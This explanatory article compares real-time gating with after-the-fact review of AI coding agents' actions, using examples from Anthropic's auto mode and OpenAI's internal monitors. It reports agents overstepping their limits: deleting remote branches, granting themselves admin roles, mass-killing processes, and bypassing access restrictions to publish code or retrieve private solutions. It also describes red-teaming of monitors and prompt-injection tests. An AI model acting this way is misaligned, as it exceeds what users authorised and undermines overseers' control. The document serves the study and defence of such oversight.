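# Real-time gating and after-the-fact review of AI agents' actions

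## What a judge can see before and after an agent acts

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by operating software. Unlike a chatbot, which only replies with text, an agent can run commands, edit files, fill in web forms or send email, continuing, often for dozens of steps, until it marks the task as finished. These steps change real files and accounts, so the companies that build and use agents have a judge check the agents' actions. The judge is usually a second language model, but sometimes a set of fixed rules or a person.

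The judge can check each action before it runs or review the work afterwards. Checking beforehand can prevent harm that a later review could only detect, but a later review gives the judge more information, including the results of the actions. Developers and researchers disagree about how much the extra information is worth, and the measurements so far are mixed.

### Actions, trajectories and prefixes

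An agent acts through tools, such as a shell that runs typed commands, a browser, or an email account. A tool call, or action, is one operation and its arguments, such as the delete command and the names of the files to delete. The model only produces text. When that text has the form of a tool call, the surrounding software performs the operation and returns the output. The model then reads the output and proposes its next call.

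Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeJudge*, a study of agents that probe computer systems for security holes, write the full record of a run as a request followed by pairs of actions and outputs:

τ = (u, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ))

Here u is the user's request, aₖ is the k-th action and oₖ is its output. The whole record is the trajectory. In their data a trajectory ran to anywhere between 6 and 170 actions, with a median of 38.5. The prefix is the part that already exists when the agent proposes action aₖ:

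pₖ = (u, (a₁, o₁), …, (aₖ₋₁, oₖ₋₁))

A gate is a function of the prefix and the proposed action, and it answers before anything happens:

gate(pₖ, aₖ) → allow or block

After-the-fact review is a function of the whole trajectory, and it returns a verdict on actions that have already run:

review(τ) → a verdict on each of a₁, …, aₙ

The gate and the reviewer may each also have a written policy to apply. The reviewer sees everything the gate sees, plus the action's output and all later steps. An ideal reviewer would therefore do at least as well as an ideal gate, but a real reviewer can do worse because there is more to misread in a longer record.

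### A request to clean up old branches

Programmers on a shared project keep unfinished work on separate branches, with local branches on their own laptops and remote branches on a server the whole team uses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, used a name pattern to select the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode, a setting in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place, would stop that command because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

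In the notation above, u is the request, a₁ lists the branches, a₂ applies the pattern and a₃ is the deletion. The gate must judge a₃ from u, a₁, o₁, a₂ and o₂. The counts and later events in this table are hypothetical but ordinary.

| | Gate, just before the delete | Reviewer, an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| The request | "Clean up old branches" | The same words, and the user's complaint: "I meant the ones on my laptop" |
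| The selection | 60 remote branches, of which 14 match the pattern | The same |
| The delete | A command that has not run | The command, and the server's reply that 14 branches are gone |
| Open pull requests | Unknown, unless the agent looked them up | Three have closed |
| Other people | Nothing yet | A colleague is asking where a week's work went |
| The agent's later steps | None exist | A cheerful message that the repository is tidy |

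A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch into the main version of the project, with the team's discussion attached. On GitHub, deleting a branch closes all the open pull requests associated with it (GitHub, 2022).

Some of the blanks in the gate's column could have been filled before the agent acted. The agent or the gate could have looked up the open pull requests in a second, and asking the user would have clarified what they meant. The colleague's complaint was unavailable because it did not exist yet.

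Deployed gates often receive less than the full prefix. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not their outputs, partly so that hostile text in a web page or file cannot influence it. In the branch case, it would receive the pattern but not the list of names that the pattern matched. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now also receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

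More context can make a judge less accurate. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse on a test set of agents exceeding their instructions. But the user's request helped when Caldwell and colleagues gave eight judge models varying amounts of context. With only a general policy and the proposed action, seven of the eight caught almost no violations. Once the judges could also read the request, they caught between 60% and 94%.

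It makes sense that the request counts for so much, since the same command can be right or wrong depending on what the user asked for. Anthropic explains in its documentation for auto mode that "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites shared history, while a request to force-push this branch does. If the user had named the fourteen remote branches and asked for their deletion, there would have been little doubt that the deletion was authorised.

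A judge can recognize some violations before the agent acts. In a worked example from Caldwell and colleagues, the agent may read the helpdesk tickets that an analyst's account can see but may not change who owns them. It then proposes a web request to an internal address that would reassign a hidden ticket to the analyst. The request and the command together give a judge enough information to decide without waiting for the output.

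### What a verdict can still change

A gate can block an action, and what happens next depends on the design. In Caldwell and colleagues' scheme, the surrounding software asks the agent for a different action or passes the decision to a person. Anthropic's system returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a human takes over. In the branch case, the agent might show the user the fourteen names and ask whether to go ahead, which would take the user half a minute.

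After an agent acts, a reviewer can only have the action undone, repair the damage, or use the case to prevent the next one. An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects with acceptable effort and expense. A compensating action later offsets an effect nobody can erase, as a refund offsets a wrong charge. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) distinguishes restoration from compensation and points out that an action that can be compensated for can still do serious harm before then. Restoration can also do damage, because putting back an old copy of a file can erase what a colleague has since added.

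Anthropic called the branch deletion irreversible, which is only partly true on GitHub. GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* describes a button that restores the branch behind a closed pull request. The three branches with open pull requests would therefore be easy to recover. A branch that never had a pull request has no such button, so its owner would need another copy, such as one on somebody's laptop. Whether the deletion was reversible depended on facts about each branch that the command did not contain.

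Learning from a bad run is slower but has wider effects. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks misbehaved during internal use in ways that the company's tests had not anticipated. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reads the trajectory as the model works, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, so it can review completed steps and also prevent later ones.

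### Counting the errors

A false block occurs when a gate stops a harmless action. A miss occurs when a judge lets a harmful or unauthorised action pass. Reviewers also miss such actions, and their false alarms, which don't block anything, can still lead someone to investigate or undo work that was fine.

Precision (P) is the share of flagged actions that were harmful, and recall (R) is the share of harmful actions that the judge flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), so it is low whenever either is low. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, and it is small among agents' everyday actions.

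Anthropic published error rates for a gate with two stages, a fast filter that leans towards blocking and a slower check that reconsiders whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. With both stages running, the gate blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones. Here are those rates applied to 1,000 actions, on the assumption that 12 are harmful, with counts rounded to whole actions:

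| | Block nothing | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught, of 12 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| Misses | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| False blocks, of 988 harmless actions | 0 | 84 | 4 |
| Accuracy (share of correct verdicts) | 98.8% | 91.5% | 99.4% |
| Precision | undefined | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

Plain accuracy is an unreliable measure here because a judge that blocks nothing is more accurate than the fast filter. The filter wrongly flags only about one in twelve harmless actions, but harmless actions are so common that they make up roughly seven of every eight actions it flags.

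The general relation is

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate, R the recall and f the share of harmless actions that the gate blocks. Keep the two-stage gate exactly as it is and change only the traffic. If 12% of actions are harmful, its precision is 0.97. If one action in a thousand is harmful, its precision falls to 0.17. Caldwell and colleagues, who built tasks to tempt agents out of bounds and ended up with violations in 7.7% of actions, warn for this reason that their precision and F1 figures will shift in other settings.

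Anthropic's 17% miss rate also calls for some caution because it is based on just 52 harmful actions, about nine of which were missed. The false-block rate, by contrast, is based on 10,000 real tool calls. Anthropic drew the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

F1 also gives missed violations and false alarms equal weight, though they rarely matter equally. In the *ScopeJudge* tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had the highest F1, 0.66, and caught 86% of violations when given the full prefix. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the policy, the request and the proposed action, had an F1 of just 0.55 but caught 94% of violations. It did this by flagging 19% of all actions, more than twice the share that broke the rules. If a single miss would be disastrous, a team should prefer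 the judge with the lower F1, provided it has people who can handle the extra alarms without growing tired and approving everything.

All these scores depend on who decided which actions were bad, and when. For *ScopeJudge*, five professional security testers read the prefix before each action and labelled whether the action stayed within what the user had allowed, which can be judged before the action runs. Whether it did damage is a separate question, since an agent might delete fourteen remote branches without authority and then find that nobody wanted them. A gate scored against authorization labels loses no points for consequences it could not have foreseen, so a good score is little evidence of how it would score against labels from a judge who knows the outcome.

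### Accuracy and prevented harm

Precision, recall and F1 do not measure when a detector raises the alarm. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) describes two hypothetical detectors, both 90% accurate, watching an agent that takes twenty steps. One raises the alarm at step 4, in time to prevent 80% of the harmful actions that would follow. The other raises it at the last step, when it is useful only to investigators.

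To tell such detectors apart, they propose an Early Intervention Rate, the share of the bad runs a detector catches in which the alarm comes at the first bad step or within three steps after it. An alarm before the first bad step doesn't count as early intervention, since the agent has done nothing wrong yet. One guardrail in their tests, a set of 847 text-matching rules, had a recall of 86% but an Early Intervention Rate of 0.23, slightly below the 0.24 that random timing would have given.

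Catching a bad action late would matter less if its harm could be fully repaired. Residual harm is the harm that remains after repair. If an action would do harm h, of which r remains after repair, a gate with recall G prevents G × h on average, and a review with recall V undoes V × (h − r). Ignoring the effects of false blocks, the gate therefore reduces harm more whenever G/V is greater than 1 − r/h. For example, the two-stage gate, with a recall of 0.83, reduces harm more than a hypothetical reviewer who catches 95% of harmful actions if the residual harm exceeds about 13% of the original.

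If a colleague restores a deleted branch from its closed pull request before anyone misses it, r is close to zero and the better-informed reviewer prevents more loss. If the only copy was on the server, r equals h, and even a reviewer who is always right prevents none of the loss.

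## The case for judging finished work

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recommended that people check what an agent's action produced, which they called post-facto validation. The usual practice was pre-facto validation, in which someone reads the model's code or command and approves it before it runs. They thought the later check would often be much easier, because code is hard to understand. For example, a person can open a folder after a script has run and see what happened to the files, instead of having to work out from the code what it will do on that particular machine.

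Patil and colleagues compare judging finished work to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe. They concede that checking the process might be better for an audit report, since a report on accounts that nobody examined can look just like a careful one.

In one example, a user asks an assistant with access to their email to write to their boss, and it sends a sensitive message to the wrong person. Before that, it may have queried a database, browsed the web and filtered notifications, all out of the user's sight. Feedback on such work often comes late, and developers may learn more from the overall outcome than from any single action.

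The email example doesn't fit their case well, because nobody can recall a message once enough time has passed. They therefore combine late checking with ways to undo actions, and with limits on what the agent may touch where undoing is impossible. They did not measure how much easier the late check is. Their point about reading code also depends on the checker's skill, so it may weaken as models get better at predicting what code will do. A separate argument about information holds no matter how skilled the checker becomes.

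### What the gate cannot yet see

The most obvious limitation of real-time gating is that the decision comes before the action's effect is known. In its July 2026 account of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI describes a session in which every command the model issued had begun to hang. The model then tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out without executing, and OpenAI classed the incident as low-severity, but a gate would have had to assume that the command would work.

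Later actions can also change the significance of an earlier one. Suppose an agent copies a table of customer records into a temporary folder. In one run it then computes the average order and deletes the copy. In another it attaches the copy to an outgoing message. The two runs are identical up to the moment of copying, so a gate has no basis for treating them differently at that point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to check agents, notes the general limit that a check made during a run cannot verify actions the system has yet to generate. With the customer records, the gate gets another chance when the agent tries to send the message. The limit matters more when the early action does the damage and later ones only make it visible.

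Some facts about the environment come out only when an action runs. The gate or the agent can look up open pull requests before the agent deletes a branch. It's harder to find out in advance whether a supplier's ordering system will treat a repeated order as a duplicate or ship the goods twice, or whether an old server will come back after a restart.

### Why a longer record cannot hurt an ideal judge

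A short proof establishes the later judge's advantage. Let Y be the fact in question, here whether action aₖ is harmful. A judge returns a verdict d, and ℓ(Y, d) is the loss from that verdict when the fact is Y. Let L\*(x) be the lowest average loss that any rule can achieve when it sees only x.

1. The gate sees the prefix pₖ and the proposed action aₖ. Let g\* be the best possible rule for a judge in that position. Its average cost is L\*(pₖ, aₖ).
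2. The trajectory τ contains pₖ and aₖ. A reviewer who holds τ can therefore cover up everything after aₖ and apply g\*.
3. That reviewer gives the same verdicts as the ideal gate and has the same average cost.
4. The best rule for a reviewer who reads all of τ costs no more than this rule, which ignores part of it. Hence L\*(τ) ≤ L\*(pₖ, aₖ).

The argument works again each time the record grows by an output or an action, which gives a chain:

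L\*(pₖ, aₖ) ≥ L\*(pₖ, aₖ, oₖ) ≥ … ≥ L\*(τ)

Van Rooyen (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond Blackwell* that someone with richer data can always add noise to it and proceed as if they had the poorer data. Xu and Raginsky (2020) prove in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* that adding a variable to the evidence never raises the lowest expected loss. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) gives a proof for decisions based on a growing history, which is close to an agent's situation.

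Philosophers know the result from a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces it back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected article that Hosiasson published in 1931.

The guarantee holds only on average. A misleading output can still lead an ideal judge to pass a bad action that it would have stopped if it had seen only the prefix. But the harm from such cases cannot outweigh the benefit from cases where the output helps, taken over all the outputs that might have appeared.

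The ideal reviewer and the ideal gate do equally well if no possible output or later step would change the verdict. This is probably true of Caldwell and colleagues' example of a web request that would reassign a hidden helpdesk ticket, because the request breaks the user's limits whatever the server replies.

The gain from waiting for the fuller record also has an upper limit. Van Rooyen uses a quantity called deficiency to measure how closely someone with the poorer record could imitate the richer one without knowing the truth. The extra loss from having the poorer record is at most the deficiency multiplied by the largest loss at stake. When an agent deletes an empty scratch folder, anyone could predict the rest of the record, so waiting for it gains almost nothing.

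### The conditions on the proof

The proof applies only when both judges answer the same question, so it does not cover comparing a gate that judges authorisation with a reviewer that judges harm. The later record may settle whether an action did harm, but it helps with authorisation mainly when the user says something that clarifies what they meant.

The consequences of mistakes also have to match. A false block might cause a minute's delay, while a false alarm in a review might take an afternoon to investigate. If the consequences differ, a reviewer with better evidence can still do more harm overall through its mistakes.

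Good's theorem requires the evidence to be free, and this condition causes the most trouble for agents. In Torsell's statement of the result, a coherent decision maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the choice behind the proof, in which someone either picks an act now or learns the answer to a question and then picks from the same acts. He considers Good's conclusion false as a general claim and examines what the proof presupposes.

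An agent's reviewer sees the output oₖ only after aₖ has run, when it is too late to block aₖ, so the reviewer's options differ from those available beforehand. The proof therefore shows that the ideal reviewer's verdicts are at least as good as verdicts given before aₖ runs, but not whether they prevent more harm.

The last condition is that the judge uses the evidence ideally, which no real judge does. Van Rooyen shows that the inequality still holds under some restrictions, such as requiring the judge to also satisfy a rule of fairness, but leaves computational limits to future work. A language model reading a record of 170 actions certainly has such limits.

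Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, show that a more informative experiment can lead an imperfect judge to a worse decision. They study experimenters who must hand their data to someone with a fixed procedure, such as a regulator who will apply a set statistical test.

The effect is easy to reproduce with a judge of agents. Suppose a missed harm counts as a loss of 10 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. If the chance of harm is p, passing the action has an expected loss of 10p and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so an ideal judge flags whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A cruder judge flags only when harm is more likely than not.

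From the prefix, this judge correctly puts the chance of harm at 60%. It flags the action, at an average cost of 0.4. Next it also reads the output. One time in three the output is alarming and the chance rises to 90%. Two times in three the output is reassuring, perhaps a message that everything completed successfully, and the chance falls to 45%. The judge now passes the action after every reassuring output, at an average cost of 4.5 each time. Its overall average becomes

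⅓ × 0.1 + ⅔ × 4.5 ≈ 3.0

The judge's beliefs were accurate throughout, but the additional evidence made the loss from its decisions more than seven times as large. An ideal judge would have flagged the action after either output, and its loss would have stayed at 0.4.

Iqbal and Rainforth give the exact condition under which more information can never hurt, for judges whose verdict depends only on their beliefs. The condition is that the rule's average loss, plotted against the believed chance of harm, forms a concave curve, meaning one that never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. The crude judge fails this test because its loss drops from 5 to 0.5 as the believed chance of harm passes 50%.

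### Information gap and judge shortfall

A gate can therefore lose accuracy in two ways. The information gap is the loss that even an ideal judge suffers because the outcome and the later steps do not exist yet. The judge shortfall is the further loss that comes from using the available evidence imperfectly. With L(gate) for a real gate's average loss, the full account is

L(gate) = L\*(τ) + information gap + judge shortfall

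information gap = L\*(pₖ, aₖ) − L\*(τ)

judge shortfall = L(gate) − L\*(pₖ, aₖ)

Neither the gap nor the shortfall can be negative. Iqbal and Rainforth split a fixed rule's loss in the same way, into what an ideal decision maker would lose with the same data and the extra loss from the rule's mistakes. In a related calculation for machine learning, Xu and Raginsky take the difference in loss between the best predictor that learns from data and one that knows the true model.

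The remaining term, L\*(τ), is the loss that persists even when an ideal judge has the whole record. It can be above zero because an output can look normal after something has gone wrong. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which argues for checks before execution, points out that a software test will pass if it does not cover the part of a file an agent has corrupted.

A real reviewer's loss is L\*(τ) plus its own shortfall. It gives better verdicts than the gate only if its shortfall is smaller than the information gap plus the gate's shortfall. Suppose L\*(τ) is 0.1, the information gap is 0.3 and the gate's shortfall is 0.4, so the gate's loss is 0.8. A reviewer with a shortfall of 0.5 has a loss of 0.6, which is lower than the gate's even though the reviewer uses its evidence less well. If the long record confuses the reviewer and raises its shortfall to 0.9, its loss is 1.0, which is higher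 than the gate's.

The two losses also have different remedies. A better model or clearer instructions can shrink the shortfall, and sometimes so can giving the gate existing outputs that its designers had withheld. None of these changes narrows the information gap, because that requires finding out more about the consequences before the action takes effect.

Patil and colleagues argue that a script is harder to interpret than its result. If they are right, a reviewer of finished work has both more evidence than a gate and an easier job interpreting it. This is the best case for judging finished work, and it means that reviewers should in practice be more accurate than gates by a wider margin than the extra evidence alone would explain.

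### What better verdicts are worth after the harm

Suppose an agent that tidies a customer database proposes to merge two records that seem to describe the same person. Given everything in the prefix, there is a 0.2 chance that they belong to different people. A wrong merge would create 10 hours of work for the company, and blocking a correct one would create 1 hour.

An ideal gate blocks the merge, because allowing it loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours on average, while blocking it loses 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 hours. Better reasoning cannot reduce that 0.8-hour loss, because by assumption nothing in the prefix separates the good merges from the bad ones.

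With after-the-fact review, the merge goes ahead and an ideal reviewer examines the result. If the two customers turn out to be different people, someone separates the records. The residual harm, r, includes the labour of the repair. The average loss is 0.2 × r, which is less than the gate's 0.8 hours only if r is below 4. If r is 2 hours, the average loss is 0.4 hours, half the gate's. But if the company has already posted one customer's details to the other and no repair is possible, r is 10 and the average loss is 2 hours, two and a half times the gate's, even though every verdict was correct.

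The break-even point depends heavily on how suspicious the action looked beforehand. Here is the same calculation for other chances of harm, with the costs unchanged:

| Chance of harm, given the prefix | Ideal gate's verdict | Ideal gate's average loss | Review loses less if residual harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Allow | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | Allow | 0.50 | 10 |
| 0.2 | Block | 0.80 | 4 |
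| 0.5 | Block | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | Block | 0.10 | 0.11 |

When an action has less than about a 9% chance of doing harm, an ideal gate lets it through, because blocking it would lose more than it saved on average. The gate then prevents no harm, so after-the-fact review does better if it can repair any of the damage. Most of an agent's everyday actions are probably in this range. When an action is 90% likely to do harm, waiting to review it makes sense only if almost all the damage could be repaired.

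This calculation favours review more than the earlier comparison of recall rates did, because the earlier one ignored the damage done by false blocks. It also overstates the case for review, because it assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake and always steps in before the harm has spread.

### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

OpenAI has used after-the-fact review on a large scale. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a monitor that the company had built by March with its own model GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor read the complete record of a session, including the agent's reasoning and tool outputs, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It then assigned a category and severity level and passed suspicious cases to people.

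Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious conduct such as coherent scheming.

That is about seven moderate alerts a day, which a small team could investigate without interrupting anyone else's work. A gate has to check every action. If the two-stage gate Anthropic described, with its false-block rate of 0.4%, had checked ten million trajectories of thirty harmless actions each, it would have blocked about 1.2 million actions by mistake. The comparison is rough, since the two systems detect different things and Anthropic's gate returns most refusals to the agent, not to a person. But it shows why a company with this much traffic might want to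 review some actions afterwards.

The monitor raised few alerts, but it could still have missed a lot of misconduct. According to Tarre, it flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others. But employees can report only what they notice, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misconduct in real traffic.

The company also said that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage. Later in the year two outside researchers, one from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system as it stood on July 21. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they found a number of new vulnerabilities. By late October the company had a layered system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026)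 describes it as starting with probes of a model's internal activity, continuing with automated reviewers and investigators, and ending with a human response.

A complete record can help reviewers find the cause of an agent's behavior, as in one case from the March account. An agent met an "access denied" error, made several attempts to get past it, and eventually switched to an approach that stayed within the restriction. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged the attempts. After it rewrote the instructions, such incidents became less frequent but did not stop. A gate could have blocked each attempt, but someone would still have had to review the session to find the cause.

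OpenAI recognised that the delay is a drawback. If a session lasts six hours, a bad action in its first minute may go unnoticed for up to six and a half hours. The company said a faster monitor would be more valuable for security and might eventually allow checks before actions ran.

### When acceptable steps add up

The model in OpenAI's July account had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. During one task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and it tried to retrieve them. OpenAI gives this as its example of steps that each look acceptable but together produce something unacceptable.

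The incident is good evidence for judging a sequence of actions as a whole, but weaker evidence for waiting until the sequence has ended. While the work was still going on, the model stated openly, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was working around a control. A gate with access to the full record up to that point could have read those statements. A gate that considered each command by itself would have missed the pattern, but a designer can avoid this by giving the gate the earlier record.

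OpenAI's remedy is consistent with this reading, since the monitor it added works while the session is running. If the monitor pauses the session, the user decides whether the model should continue. The company also found that better results on tests it had built from the incidents led to safer behaviour in real use. Its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, so it trained the new model to keep them. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions.

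To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than had been caught before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it published no rates. The replay was only approximate, because the model does not act identically each time and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment perfectly. The company then restored limited internal access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before its July account.

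The new tests came from finished runs, and they are perhaps the best argument for keeping and studying full records. With only a check that allowed or blocked each action, OpenAI would not have learned that its models were forgetting their instructions.

In one of the incidents, however, the lesson came too late to prevent the effect. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a pull request on GitHub, and bypassed restrictions on outside access to publish its method. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but several other contestants had already seen and used the method, and six later record-setting entries cite the model's submission.

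## The case for checking every action before it runs

A gate with access to the model's instructions could have blocked its NanoGPT pull request without information about who would copy the method, and OpenAI would then not have had to withdraw anything.

People who want to gate every action point out that if an agent has deleted a database or published a password, a correct verdict an hour later comes too late to prevent the harm. They also think that a judge can recognise many violations from the request and the proposed action alone, in which case waiting for the outcome gains little.

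In August, Anthropic described three actions that auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, had stopped inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive had failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. In the third, during a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of GPUs during training runs.

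A judge needs hardly any context to assess the billing case, since full control is more than read-only access whatever the agent does with it. In the mass shutdown, the judge could not be sure from the command alone that anyone still needed the jobs. Blocking was still sensible, because a wrong block would have led to a question for the user, while a wrong approval could have destroyed every run in progress.

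### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sends only some actions to its classifier. Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers, and those in the first run immediately. This tier contains tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files or searching code, and commands the user has permanently allowed. Auto mode suspends a user's permission rules if they are too broad, such as a rule allowing every Python program, because they would let almost anything through.

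The second tier consists of file edits inside the project folder. Anthropic also lets these run unchecked, because the user can review them afterward with version control. The third tier covers shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside that folder. The classifier judges each of these actions before it runs.

The classifier's fast filter gives a one-word verdict, and if it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. Otherwise, in a slower check, the same model rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. It compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover things like mass deletion, disabling logs and pushing code straight to a shared main branch. It then looks for an exception, such as installing a package that the project already lists, and finally checks whether the user authorised the action. A question like "can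 we fix this?" doesn't count as authorisation.

A harmless-looking command can do something dangerous. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the command shows only the script's name. The classifier therefore has instructions to judge what the script does, using the text the agent wrote earlier in the session. This partly answers Patil and colleagues' complaint that code is hard to check in advance, since a language model can read a long script in full every time, which few people do.

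An agent can continue after a refusal, so a false block usually leads to just one retry. But the next attempt may be either a safer method or a workaround to the same end, and the gate has to judge which. When a software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) manually refused an agent several times, the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still within the limit.

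When the agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the classifier checks the assignment first and reads the second agent's whole action history afterwards. By then, the classifier can only attach a warning to the results.

Auto mode began as an option, but according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on almost every kind of account. If its classifier returns no verdict, for instance because a server timed out, Claude Code denies the action.

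### The published error rates

The gate's false-block rate of 0.4% and miss rate of 17% come from tests that Anthropic published in March. The miss rate is based on 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had allowed, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

The gate also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. That figure is more precise, but Anthropic generated the attempts for the test and disguised many of them.

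In both sets of harmful actions, adding the slower reasoning check made the gate miss more. The fast filter alone missed 1.8% of the leaks, and the slower check roughly tripled that rate. The slower check can only add misses because it reviews only what the filter has flagged, so it can approve an action the filter blocked but can't block one the filter approved. Anthropic accepted the extra misses to avoid most of the filter's false blocks.

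Later tests suggest that the classifier can improve by using more of the information available before an action, without learning the action's outcome. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public, which anyone can look up before an upload. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

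The gate matters less where the agent already behaves well. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, tried 720 times with each of three Claude models to hijack the agent through instructions hidden in the content it read. No attempt succeeded with auto mode on, and an average of 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

### Danger recognised, consent misread

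When Anthropic examined the overeager actions that its classifier had missed, it found that in most cases the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, or treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

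These misses are hard to explain if gates fail mainly because they act too early. When the agent proposed a force-push, the user had already either agreed to it or not. The command's output would have shown the new state of the branch, but not what the user wanted.

How to classify such a miss depends on where the evidence of consent was. If the session already showed that the user had not agreed, the miss is part of the judge shortfall, and a better judge could avoid it. If only a later complaint would reveal the user's wishes, the miss belongs to the information gap. If the user never states the limit, an ideal reviewer with the whole trajectory would be as uncertain as the gate, so the loss falls under L\*(τ), which waiting cannot reduce.

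Some evidence suggests that unstated limits are common, at least in tests designed to include them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete branches and stored files. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised ones. Auto mode did not send 93 of the 253 actions to its classifier, because they were file edits inside the project folder. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues say their result is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their test places permitted and forbidden targets close together on purpose.

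*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tests newer versions of three products on the same 128 tasks. The gates approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier output.

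Yang and colleagues then tried two remedies on the recorded actions. Switching to a stronger model from the same company did not reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the slower check and the software treats a missing verdict as a block. Adding one statement of whose files, which component and which environment the agent could touch cut miss rates from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the gates also blocked fewer authorised actions.

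The statement also helped the agents. When all three repeated the tasks with the limits spelled out, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. These statements came straight from the answer key, and real users will rarely write ones as complete. Still, the result suggests that getting users to say what is allowed before the agent starts could prevent many of these errors.

The obvious way for an agent to confirm that the user consents to an action is to ask. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This is convenient for someone who wants to leave an agent running overnight, but it probably leaves the classifier with less evidence of consent.

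### What people catch when they approve each action

Before automated gates, the user decided whether an agent's action could run. Claude Code asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. By August, Anthropic reported, users were approving 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that they examine some kinds of request more closely than others.

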